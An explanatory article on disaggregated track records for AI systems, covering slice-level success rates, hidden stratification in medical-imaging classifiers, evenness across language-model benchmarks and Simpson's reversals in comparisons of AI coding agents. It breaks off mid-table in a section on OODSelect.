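# Disaggregated track records for finding where an AI system's competence ends

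## What is a disaggregated track record, and what does an average leave out?

A track record is a log of tasks that an AI system has attempted, with a graded outcome for each. People usually report it as an aggregate score, which is a single success rate over all the tasks. A disaggregated track record splits the same log into slices and gives a success rate for each. A slice is a subset of the tasks that share a stated property, such as subject (contract law), task type (summarising a document) or difficulty. People mostly want this breakdown to decide what work to give the system. A lawyer who knows that an assistant is right 94% of the time overall still doesn't know whether to trust it with a particular lease.

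The name comes from research on fairness, where the slices are groups of people. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a disaggregated evaluation as one that assesses and reports performance separately for different groups, for instance by race and gender. The paper compares this to medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration requires separate trial results by race, gender and age. Face recognition researchers had been splitting their results by demographic group, pose or lighting since the early 2000s.

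Results can be broken down by features of the problem as well as by groups of people. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, asked for breakdowns by any feature that researchers know or suspect affects performance. They also asked researchers to publish the result on every test instance, so that others could make their own breakdowns. This would have been a large change in practice, since a 2018 analysis they cite found that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results. Evaluators of language models and agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools) have since started to break down their results. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use "disaggregated" to describe reporting by task domain, product line or user segment.

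### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose the slices don't overlap and together cover the whole log. Let w be a slice's share of the tasks and p the system's success rate on it. The list of shares is the case mix. The aggregate score A is then

A = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where k is the number of slices. As an example, take a company whose AI system has read 10,000 invoices, most of them typed and a few handwritten.

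| Slice | Tasks | Share | Success rate | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 9,500 | 95% | 96% | 9,120 | 380 |
| Handwritten | 500 | 5% | 56% | 280 | 220 |
| All invoices | 10,000 | 100% | 94% | 9,400 | 600 |

The aggregate success rate is 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.56 = 0.94. Handwritten invoices make up 5% of the work but 37% of the failures (220 of 600). A handwritten invoice is eleven times as likely to go wrong as a typed one.

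A slice affects the aggregate only in proportion to its share. If the system could no longer read handwriting, the aggregate would fall from 94% to 91.2%, which a manager might easily put down to a bad month. Inferring a slice's accuracy from the aggregate is even harder. A system with an aggregate of 94% could misread every handwritten invoice and get 98.9% of the typed ones right, or read every handwritten invoice correctly and get 93.7% of the typed ones right. The aggregate therefore narrows accuracy on typed invoices to a range of about five points, but accuracy on handwritten ones could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

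The aggregate can also change while the system stays the same. If the company takes on suppliers who write by hand and the handwritten share rises to 30%, the aggregate falls to 84%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a similar case in which an agent has two tasks and succeeds with probability 0.2 on one and 0.8 on the other. Its overall success rate is 35% when the first task comes up three quarters of the time, and 65% when the second does.

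An average also requires a choice of weights. Counting the two invoice slices equally gives 76%, which is also a legitimate average. Burnell and colleagues observe that the leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, uses equal weights without much discussion, so a task about sports affects the score as much as one about causal reasoning. *Rigor in AI* (2025) gives an example from recommender systems, where averaging over ratings, over users or over items can lead to contradictory conclusions about which system is best. In one paper, Kawano and colleagues weight every task type equally on a benchmark but weight by traffic for a deployed service, reasoning that an error there matters in proportion to the traffic it affects.

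An average also leaves out whether failures are predictable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) contrasts an agent that fails on specific tasks with one that fails at random at the same rate. Both could score 94%. Slicing the results can help locate the first agent's failures if some visible property distinguishes the tasks it fails. If every task carries the same 6% risk of failure, there is no boundary to find. Real systems lie somewhere in between. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of a report by the US standards agency, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. One set has word problems about simple tables, and the other has logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. On the table problems, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question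 and more between questions. Finer slicing therefore seems likely to reveal more about failures on the table problems than on the logical arguments.

### The boundary depends on the use

The competence boundary separates tasks on which the success rate meets the level a given use requires from tasks on which it does not. The log supplies the success rates, but the required level has to come from another source.

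Suppose the company wants to pay invoices automatically and can tolerate one misreading in twenty, so it requires 95% accuracy. The system meets that standard on typed invoices but not on handwritten ones, so the boundary of its competence lies between them. For a searchable archive, where a misread line wastes a minute of a clerk's time, 50% might be enough, and both kinds of invoice would fall within the boundary. For figures that go straight into a tax return, the company may want 99%, which the system doesn't reach on either kind.

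The required level often depends on what would happen without the system. If a clerk reads 90% of handwritten invoices correctly, the clerk is a better choice than a system that reads 56% correctly. But if the invoices are faded carbon copies and the clerk reads only 45% correctly, the system is the better choice, even at 56%. On typed invoices the clerk may reach 99%, and the company may still accept three more errors per hundred to save money. So the required level can differ between slices as well as between uses, and any rule for deferral (passing a task from the system to a person) needs an estimate of how well the person would do.

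That estimate needs to be broken down too. Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system for breast cancer screening that outperformed six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that compared only overall performance would have chosen the AI system and missed those cancers, whereas the breakdown suggests using both the system and radiologists. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government AI institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends statistically robust human baselines for such comparisons.

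How a system is used also determines what counts as a failure. The same guidance gives the example of a hiring tool, which one firm mainly wants to avoid missing strong candidates and another mainly wants to filter out weak ones. The two firms would count different errors in the same log of applications, and could well draw the boundary of the tool's competence in different places.

A track record can locate the boundary of a system's competence only as finely as its slices divide the cases, however carefully someone sets the required level. If 200 of the typed invoices are in Hungarian and the system misreads nearly all of them, but no label records the language, readers can't see those failures in the 96% figure. This is called hidden stratification.

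### What each entry must hold

Slicing works only if whoever keeps the log writes down enough at the time. Each entry needs six things.

1. The version of the system, with its settings and the provider that runs it, because a success rate pooled over several versions may describe none of them.
2. A description of the task, preferably the exact input, so that an analyst can later form slices that nobody had in mind at the start.
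3. Properties fixed before the attempt, such as subject, language or document length, because only these can sort a new task before the system begins on it. ("Took more than forty steps" is no use for this, and it may be a symptom of failure.)
4. The outcome of each attempt, because a success on the third try is worth less to most users than a success on the first.
5. The grading method, and who or what applied it, because a lenient grader can make a weak slice look strong.
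6. How the task came to the system, because if staff send it only the easy cases, its success rate describes easy cases.

Public records often lack even the basic items. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathered evaluation results for 22,235 models into a common format and found that 98% of rows did not identify the platform that had run the model. If each of the 31 source formats counts equally, the field is present in 27% of rows on average, so the weights change the average here too. Batzner and colleagues cite the example of LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same test of academic knowledge because different software administered the test.

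The outcome field needs care because repeated attempts can be scored in several ways. If each attempt at a task independently has a 56% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 91%, and the chance that all three succeed is 18%. If a log stores only "solved", without the number of tries, a reader can't tell which of these three success rates applies.

Grading errors deserve more attention than they usually get, because an error confined to one slice can look like a real strength or weakness of the system. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives some examples. On the airline section of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, faulty checks underestimated performance on Chrome browser tasks by 28%. An analyst slicing those records would have found a false strength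 in airline tasks and a false weakness in browser tasks. Human graders also make mistakes. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, studied votes on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. When one answer to a mathematics problem was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74% of the time.

Some formats now keep most of these fields together. *Every Eval Ever* has an optional file for individual results, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to about 160,000 test questions. OpenEval stores the original question separately from the version the model received, along with the model's configuration, the response and the score. Both formats were developed around benchmarks, where it is already clear how a task reached the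 system.

### Benchmarks and logs of real use

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, often with known answers, that evaluators can put to one system after another. Its designers choose the questions, and so the case mix. They can include 200 handwritten invoices to test how well a system reads handwriting, even if a typical company sees five a week. In a log of real use, the case mix depends on what people bring to the system. The log contains the actual work, but its case mix changes over time, it has few examples of rare tasks, and there is often no answer key.

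NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, the success rate on the wider population of similar questions. Running the system many times on the same questions can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as anyone likes. But as Milletarì and Kundu point out, repetition doesn't remove the uncertainty about questions outside the benchmark, and it can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

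A test and a log of real use can also measure different things. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a face-verification system that controls entry to a workplace. Testers can show it stored images, or they can have employees and outsiders try to get through the door. The stored images may not match the lighting and poses at the entrance, and testing with them leaves out the guard who decides whether to act on the system's answer. A log of real use measures the system and the guard together, which is usually what the employer cares about, but this makes it harder to tell which of the two failed.

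Data from real use may also have a case mix that doesn't suit other users. Jung and colleagues examined 135,634 LMArena votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI development. Over 1,000 were only greetings, and 205 asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis, so the overall ranking would have been a poor guide for a firm that mainly processes data. Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets users choose slices and set their own weights. In terms of the formula, users supply their own w and take p from someone else's log. This is sensible as long as the tasks within each slice resemble the user's own.

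Borrowing p also assumes that the graded tasks in a slice are typical of the slice. On a benchmark, the evaluator can ensure this by grading every task or a random sample. In deployed systems, as Kawano and colleagues note, a conversation often reaches a human grader because of a complaint or a flag, and the success rate among those conversations may differ considerably from the rate among the rest.

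## How large are the failures that good averages have hidden?

The unlabelled Hungarian invoices were invented, but radiologists have measured real cases. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues named the problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020; a shorter version circulated in 2019). Epidemiologists already knew a similar problem as the spectrum effect, in which a diagnostic test works better on some kinds of patient than on others. Image classifiers are prone to hidden stratification because their labels are coarser than the diseases. The label "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, some central and some near the edge of the lung. Serious diseases also tend to be rarer than mild ones, so a system may miss the kind that matters most.

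Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected a system to do badly on a slice under any of four conditions. The slice may be rare, so the system has few examples to learn from. Its labels may be wrong more often than other labels. Its distinguishing features may be subtle. Or it may lack a spurious correlate, a feature that accompanies the disease in most examples without causing it.

They also described three ways to look for such slices. In schema completion, experts list the subclasses in advance and label the test data accordingly. This is slow and can't reveal a subclass the experts didn't think of. In error auditing, someone looks for a pattern in the system's mistakes and measures it. This takes less work, but it depends on that person noticing the pattern and can easily miss rare cases. In the third method, an algorithm groups similar images and checks whether any group has an unusually high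 error rate, but a person still has to work out what the images in that group have in common.

### From dolphins to hip fractures

The first experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small, ordinary photographs in 20 broad categories, each containing five equally common subclasses. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on the broad categories alone and then checked its accuracy on each subclass. Most categories contained a subclass on which the network did far worse than on the category as a whole, in the worst case by over 30 points. When they shuffled the subclass labels within each category, the variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so chance could account for about a third of the original variance.

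They then deliberately damaged the training data. Removing three quarters of the dolphin pictures lowered accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on all marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. Dolphins are a fifth of that category, so their 14-point fall accounts for about three of the four points. Removing three quarters of the mountain pictures lowered accuracy on mountains from 90% to 71%, and mislabeling a quarter of them lowered it to 73%. In both cases, accuracy on the broader category that includes mountains fell only five points.

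The first medical experiment tested a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Its AUC was 0.994. (AUC is the chance that a system scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.) The network detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. It missed both kinds about five times as often as fractures in general. Cervical fractures were an eighth of the cases but, at those rates, more than half of the misses. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the network caught 95.7% of subtrochanteric fractures, which are lower on the bone and were even rarer (29 cases).

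The choice of measure can also hide a gap. In the hip results, the differences in detection rate were statistically significant at the score threshold chosen for use, but the differences in AUC were not.

In MURA, a public set of limb X-rays, radiologists had labelled each study only as normal or abnormal during routine work. A network trained on those labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 on images with implanted metal and 0.76 on images with degenerative joint disease. A radiologist who reviewed the images found that only 60% of the degenerative cases had originally been labelled abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures. Degenerative disease was the most common of the three abnormalities the radiologist labelled, and metal the least. So a network can do badly even on a relatively large slice if the slice's labels are poor and the signs of disease are faint.

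### Why a chest drain misled the system

The best-known case concerns pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. CXR-14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays, has labels for pneumothorax but not for drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a network that reproduced a well-known result on this set. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. A radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or undrained.

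The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on images with a drain and 0.77 on images without one. Its pneumothorax detections were correct 90% of the time on images with a drain and 60% of the time on images without one.

This probably happens because a network can reduce its training error by detecting drains, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax they have already found. In the training images, the drain and the label usually appear together, and the drain is much easier to detect than a thin rim of air. The shortcut also scores well on the test images, because they come from the same collection and 80% of their pneumothoraces have drains too, but it fails on patients whose pneumothorax nobody has diagnosed yet.

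The problem lies in the test set's mix of cases as well as in what the model learned. Undrained cases are 20% of the pneumothoraces in the test set, but nearly all of the cases in which an alert would help anyone. For a hospital that wants to catch untreated pneumothoraces, the relevant figure is 0.77. But untreated pneumothoraces are often small, and radiologists commonly miss them too, so part of the gap may come from harder images rather than the shortcut.

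Clustering could have pointed to the same problem. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal representation of them and compared a high-error group with a low-error one. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. The same method found almost nothing on MURA, where degenerative disease made up 12% of the high-error group and 8% of the low-error group, although the radiologist's labels had shown a large gap there.

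### A system that passed the same test

In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) later looked for the drain problem in a commercial chest X-ray system and didn't find it. They tested the system on 2,557 studies that three specialist radiologists had labelled. They looked at simple pneumothorax and at tension pneumothorax, a dangerous form in which the air pushes the heart and windpipe aside. For each, they checked four slices: patients with no drain, patients with no fractures, patients with no air under the skin, and patients X-rayed lying down or half upright.

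For simple pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 without a drain. All eight comparisons met the study's standard of non-inferiority, which required the confidence interval for the difference in AUC to stay above −0.05. That margin is loose for a system this good. An AUC of 0.931 would have been within it, though the chance of ranking a healthy patient above a sick one would have risen from 1.9% to 6.9%. The actual results were much tighter, with an interval of −0.002 to 0.011 for undrained simple pneumothorax and a lowest bound of −0.030 across all slices.

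The two systems differed mainly in their labels. The commercial system had learned to report 124 separate findings, including drains. A network that has to report drains and pneumothoraces separately gains less by treating one as the other. Seah and colleagues point out that the largest drop, 0.013, was for patients who were not upright, the only one of the four slices that the training labels didn't cover. But pneumothoraces are harder to see on those images anyway. The labels are a plausible explanation, though nobody tested it by training the same network with and without the extra ones.

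The study has other limits. The test images came from the same population as the training images, and only 49 showed a tension pneumothorax. The system's maker funded the work and employed most of its authors, although Oakden-Rayner, also an author, declared no interests. The comparisons used only AUC, and as with the hip fractures, there can be a gap in missed cases without a significant gap in AUC. Even so, a drop like the one in CXR-14, from 0.87 to 0.77, would have been obvious. The drain failure came from one way of labelling data, and better labels may well prevent it.

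### Slices that age and sex don't show

A system's failures may not follow age and sex, which are the easiest slices to check because hospitals usually record them. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a 2025 study of mammograms, found that systems missed more abnormalities where the tissue was pulled out of shape, a sign called architectural distortion, even after adjusting for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with missed findings, though density did affect false alarms.

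Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, compared grouping test images by recorded attributes with letting an algorithm find the groups. They used one system that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and another that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. The algorithm sorted each set of test images into 15 groups, using a general-purpose description of each image and the system's own prediction, without the correct answers. On the chest X-rays, it repeatedly found groups with under 60% accuracy, while most groups were around 90%. Grouping the X-rays by recorded attributes, which included age, sex and other illnesses, gave a narrower range of accuracy and no group that low. On the skin images, the algorithm found a group of 738 lesions, about 1% of the test set, that the system classified with 5% accuracy.

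Recorded attributes therefore exposed smaller gaps than discovered groups, but the comparison favours the algorithm. The group of 738 contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so at 5% accuracy nearly all the errors must have been false alarms. The algorithm used the system's predictions, so it had probably collected lesions that the system classified as malignant. Because malignant lesions are rare in this set, most groups formed that way would consist largely of false alarms. A clinic could still use such a group, for instance by sending every lesion in it to a dermatologist, but the group is defined by the system's output rather than by a fact about the patient, such as having no chest drain.

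A controlled test gives better support for the method. Bissoto and colleagues added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, both more common on images with disease, and treated only one as recorded. Slicing by the recorded mark missed the much larger gap that the other mark caused. The algorithm, which had no information about either mark, found groups that matched this gap.

### Evenness in language model benchmarks

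The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea of hidden stratification to language models and observes that leaderboards rarely publish scores by slice. The broadest measurement so far is in *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025), which tested 36 openly available models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. It used a measure called Harmony, which is how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark.

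Most benchmarks don't come divided into suitable parts, so the method divides them itself. For each question, it takes the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words and averages them over the words of the correct answer. Two questions count as similar if these averages are similar. A clustering algorithm then divides the benchmark into between 2 and 20 subdomains, choosing the number that separates them best. On questions written to test this measure of similarity, it matched 78% of items with a paraphrase and only 2% with a question that shared their wording but not their meaning. The clusters matched the subject labels of a set of high-school exams fairly well, but far from perfectly.

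Let w be a subdomain's share of the questions, a the model's accuracy on it, and μ the model's overall accuracy. Each subdomain receives a mass

p ∝ w · exp(−((a − μ)/b)²)

where b is a width set from the spread of the accuracies. The masses add up to 1, and a subdomain far from the average gets little. Harmony is the entropy of the masses divided by its maximum, which is 1 when all the masses are equal and close to 0 when one subdomain has nearly all of it. The invoice log from the previous section scores about 0.08.

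Harmony depends on both the size of each subdomain and how far its success rate is from the average. If the system read typed and handwritten invoices equally well, the average would be accurate for both, yet Harmony would still be only 0.29 because 95% of the invoices are typed. If the log were half typed and half handwritten, with success rates of 96% and 56%, Harmony would be 1 despite the 40-point gap, because both subdomains would be equally far from the average. A low score is a reason to look at the subdomains, but there can be a large gap between them even when the score is high.

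Harmony varied substantially across the 19 benchmarks, and where its average was low, it also tended to vary more from model to model. Uzunoğlu and colleagues then removed near-duplicate questions from overrepresented subdomains. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, stayed fairly stable, but scores on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, often shifted by a statistically significant amount. Part of this difference came from the method, which removed more questions from benchmarks with lower Harmony.

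Harmony fell with size in the Qwen and Llama families but rose in Gemma and OLMo, so larger models were not reliably more even across subjects. In two OLMo models, harmony rose over most of training while overall accuracy barely changed, so a model's strengths can shift between subjects without much change in its average.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also published accuracies by subdomain for several tests. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. The last six rows come from MMLU, a large exam of academic subjects, and the last column is worked out from the published percentages.

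| Test | Overall | Lowest subdomain | Highest subdomain | Questions in the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.3% | 86.1% | 93.6% | about 350 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 84.2% | 79.9% | 87.2% | 154 |
| College biology | 91.0% | 87.0% | 93.4% | 46 |
| College mathematics | 68.0% | 52.6% | 100% | 19 |
| College physics | 69.6% | 57.1% | 100% | 14 |
| College computer science | 68.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 10 |
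| US history | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% | 6 |
| Anatomy | 80.7% | 50.0% | 100% | 4 |

Where the lowest subdomain has more than 40 questions, its score is within about five points of the overall score. The large gaps are in slices of 4 to 19 questions, where one or two answers can change the score a lot. For example, the smaller Qwen3-4B beat this model on special relativity by 71% to 57%, but that is only ten right answers against eight. Some of these gaps may be real, but many could be false alarms.

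### How often, and how badly

These studies can't show how often a good average hides a bad slice. That would require choosing systems at random and slicing them all in the same way. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues worked partly from problems that a radiologist had already noticed. Pneumothorax is one of 14 conditions in CXR-14, and they call the example "quite extreme". Striking failures are more likely to be published than uneventful checks, though a manufacturer has reason to publish a clean result.

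The CIFAR-100 experiment comes closest to an unselected sample because it covered all 20 categories. Most of them had a subclass far below the average. Together with the spread in Harmony across benchmarks, this suggests that uneven performance is normal, but it's less clear how often the unevenness is large enough to change a decision. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a January 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, still lists hidden stratification among the recurring failures that high overall scores can mask.

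The size of a gap is also a poor guide to the harm it does. The AUC for degenerative joint disease was 0.15 below the overall AUC on MURA, and the AUC for undrained pneumothorax was 0.10 below it on CXR-14. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider the larger gap mostly harmless because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected, but missing an undrained pneumothorax could leave a life-threatening condition untreated.

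## When does the total point the opposite way from its parts?

Averages can also mislead when comparing two systems. Suppose an office has logged 1,000 tasks for each of two AI systems, and staff rated each task easy or hard before a system began it.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 630 of 1,000 (63%) |
| System B | 765 of 900 (85%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 815 of 1,000 (81.5%) |

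A does better than B on both easy and hard tasks, yet B is 18.5 points ahead overall. This is a Simpson's reversal, in which a comparison points one way in every slice and the other way in the total. It is named after Edward Simpson, who wrote about the effect in 1951. According to Pearl's *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013), the difference in Simpson's own example vanished in the total rather than reversing, and Cohen and Nagel had already noted a full reversal in 1934.

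The reversal happens because nine tenths of A's tasks were hard and nine tenths of B's were easy. An analyst can remove this effect by applying the same mix of tasks to both systems, which is called standardisation. With half easy and half hard tasks, A scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75% and B scores 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 50 = 67.5%. With A's original mix, B would score 53.5%. B's lead of 18.5 points is therefore the 28 points it gained from easier work minus the 9.5 points it lost by doing the same work worse. A leads under any standardised mix, by margins ranging from 5 points if every task is easy to 10 if every task is hard.

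### Why a shared test rules out a reversal

Let wᵢ be the share of tasks in slice i, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two systems' success rates there. If the shares are the same for both systems, the difference between their totals is

A − B = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₖ(aₖ − bₖ)

If A is better in every slice, every bracket is positive. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so the sum is also positive and A leads in total. Two systems that attempt the same benchmark have the same shares, so a reversal can't occur.

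Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021) prove in *Simpson's Paradox* that, with two slices, a reversal requires the two systems to have different numbers of tasks in at least one slice. They also prove that each system's success rate must differ between the slices, so slicing by something irrelevant to success, such as the day of the week, can't produce a reversal.

The proof assumes that one system leads in every category. Often none does, and then the ranking depends on the mix of questions, even when every system takes the same test. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) ranked open models separately by subject, by skill and by how culturally specific the questions were. On English questions, the median model's best and worst ranks were five places apart across subjects, three across skills and two across levels of cultural specificity.

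The score must also be a plain success rate. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that accuracy over a whole dataset is the simple average of accuracy on each item, but that precision, F1 (which combines precision with the detection rate) and BLEU (a score for translations) are not simple averages of their per-item scores. The paper is about training, but the same arithmetic affects comparisons. Precision is the share of a system's alarms that are correct, so the number of cases that count in each slice depends on how many alarms the system raises there.

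Suppose two systems read the same chest X-rays. System A raises 10 alarms on images with a chest drain, 9 of them correct, and 100 on images without one, 60 of them correct. System B raises 100 alarms on images with a drain, 85 of them correct, and 10 on images without one, 5 of them correct. A has the higher precision in both groups (90% against 85%, and 60% against 50%), but its overall precision is 63% against B's 82%.

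Scores that count only successful attempts have the same weakness. *AgentLens* (2026) rates how well coding agents work on the tasks they solve. If a weaker model solved only the easier tasks, its rating would reflect easier work. The study therefore repeated the comparison on the 22 of 47 tasks that all eight models had solved at least once, and the ranking did not change.

### Reversals in logs of real work

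A log of real use doesn't prevent this reversal, because people or software decide which system gets which task. If staff learn that system A handles difficult cases better and send those cases to it, A's total falls because it is the better system.

Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, examined 7,156 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) by five AI coding agents. Maintainers accepted 84% of routine chores but only 55% of performance improvements. The agents also did different mixes of work, with new features making up 29% of one agent's pull requests and 53% of another's. Codex had a higher acceptance rate than Devin overall (77.9% against 61.6%), but Devin had the higher rate on pull requests for software tests (64.7% against 59.6%).

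The mix of tasks probably explains little of Codex's overall lead, though. New features and bug fixes together make up more than half of every agent's work, and both have an acceptance rate of about 66%, so doing more of one and less of the other barely changes an agent's total. On bug fixes alone, Codex leads 83% to 46%. Devin's lead on tests wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

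In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found something much closer to a reversal in 33,596 pull requests from the same collection. Maintainers merged 53.8% of the pull requests that credited a co-author, usually a person, and 79.8% of those that credited none. This makes human help look harmful, but the results for each agent look very different.

| Agent | Share with a co-author | Merged with a co-author | Merged without | Difference in points |
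|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% | −4.4 |
| Copilot | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% | +41.2 |
| Cursor | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% | +3.7 |
| Devin | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% | +33.5 |
| Claude Code | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% | +5.1 |

Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, had the highest merge rate and almost never credited a co-author, so most pull requests without a co-author credit are Codex's. This isn't a full reversal, because the difference for Codex is in the same direction as the total, though it is small enough to be chance.

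Splitting the data by agent didn't settle the question either. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same project, Devin's difference shrank from 33.5 points to 1.6. Copilot's was still 36.2 points, but most of its pull requests without a co-author had only one commit (one saved set of changes), and over half were marked as unfinished drafts. Among pull requests with several commits, the difference was 4.8 points and not statistically significant. But only 38 of those lacked a co-author, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 22 points.

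The last step is also questionable. Unfinished drafts may have few commits and no co-author because nobody has worked on them yet, in which case it makes sense to compare drafts with similar numbers of commits. But a person who joins in may also add commits, which would make their number partly a result of the help being measured.

### Which properties to slice by

Pearl argues that you can't tell from the numbers alone whether to trust the slices or the total, because that depends on what causes what. Suppose a drug looks helpful overall but harmful to both men and women when each group is examined separately. Taking the drug doesn't change anyone's gender, but gender may affect both who takes it and who recovers. Gender is then a confounder, and the slices give the right answer. Now suppose patients are grouped by their blood pressure after treatment instead, and the drug works partly by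 lowering blood pressure. Comparing only patients who ended up with the same blood pressure would remove part of the drug's benefit, so the total gives the right answer.

Difficulty rated in advance plays the same role as gender. The choice of system can't affect it, but difficulty may affect which system gets the task and whether the attempt succeeds. So for the office's log, the slices are a better guide than the total, and A is the better system.

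The length of an answer is like blood pressure. The same table could describe tasks assigned at random, with the first column counting long answers with full working and the second counting short ones. B would then work most problems out at length, and A rarely would. A would still have the higher success rate at each length, but a user who chose A for that reason would get 63% of tasks right instead of 81.5%. Working problems out in full may be part of what makes B better, and comparing the systems separately at each length hides that advantage.

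Under Pearl's general rule, the back-door criterion, slicing by a single property gives the right answer if the choice of system doesn't influence that property and the property blocks every indirect route that links the choice of system to success through some other cause. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh show that the calculation is then standardisation again, which means multiplying a system's success rate in each slice by that slice's share of all tasks and adding the results. The 75% and 67.5% calculated earlier therefore estimate how each system would have done on all 2,000 tasks, provided that nothing except difficulty affected both the assignment and the outcome. If staff also sent A the messier tasks among the hard ones and didn't record this, neither the slices nor the total would be right.

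A property fixed in advance can still be the wrong one to slice by. Suppose a help desk sends premium customers' tickets to system A and everyone else's to system B. Half the problems in each group are hard, and both systems solve 90% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, so both score 70%. A ticket is urgent if the customer is premium or the problem is hard. All of A's tickets are then urgent, and it solves 70% of them. B's urgent tickets are all hard, and it solves 50% of them. Slicing by urgency makes two equal systems look 20 points apart because urgency has two causes: premium status, which determines which system gets the ticket, and difficulty, which affects whether the system solves it.

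Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay dispute part of Pearl's account. They argue that people can understand the reversal through arithmetic, without causal intuition, and that both tables can be right for the same data in the same setting if they answer different questions. In the office's log, a manager deciding which system gets the next hard task needs the slices, but a manager counting each system's failures needs the totals, which are 370 for A and 185 for B. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay also prove that a reversal can appear and disappear indefinitely as data accumulate, so one check of a growing log isn't enough.

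### When better models do worse on much of a test

When all systems take the same test, the total can't point the opposite way from every part, but it can point the opposite way from a large part if the rest outweighs it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such parts. They started from a pattern called accuracy-on-the-line. When researchers train many models on data from some sources, such as several hospitals, and test them on data from others, the models that do best on the familiar data usually do best on the new data too. Many researchers took this as evidence that models rarely rely on misleading shortcuts, such as the chest drains in the previous section.

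The method, OODSelect, searches the new data for examples that break the pattern.

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the original data and measure each one's accuracy on held-out examples from the same sources.
2. Record which of the new examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a number of examples, S, and find the S examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy on the original data.

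There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so OODSelect gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to lower the correlation. It adds a penalty if the weights don't sum to S, the chosen subset size. The search can fail because there may be no subset of that size with a negative correlation.

Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table shows the largest subset they list for each dataset, with shares calculated from the counts. The last column uses rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few unusual models.

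| New data | Examples | Selected subset | Correlation, all | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
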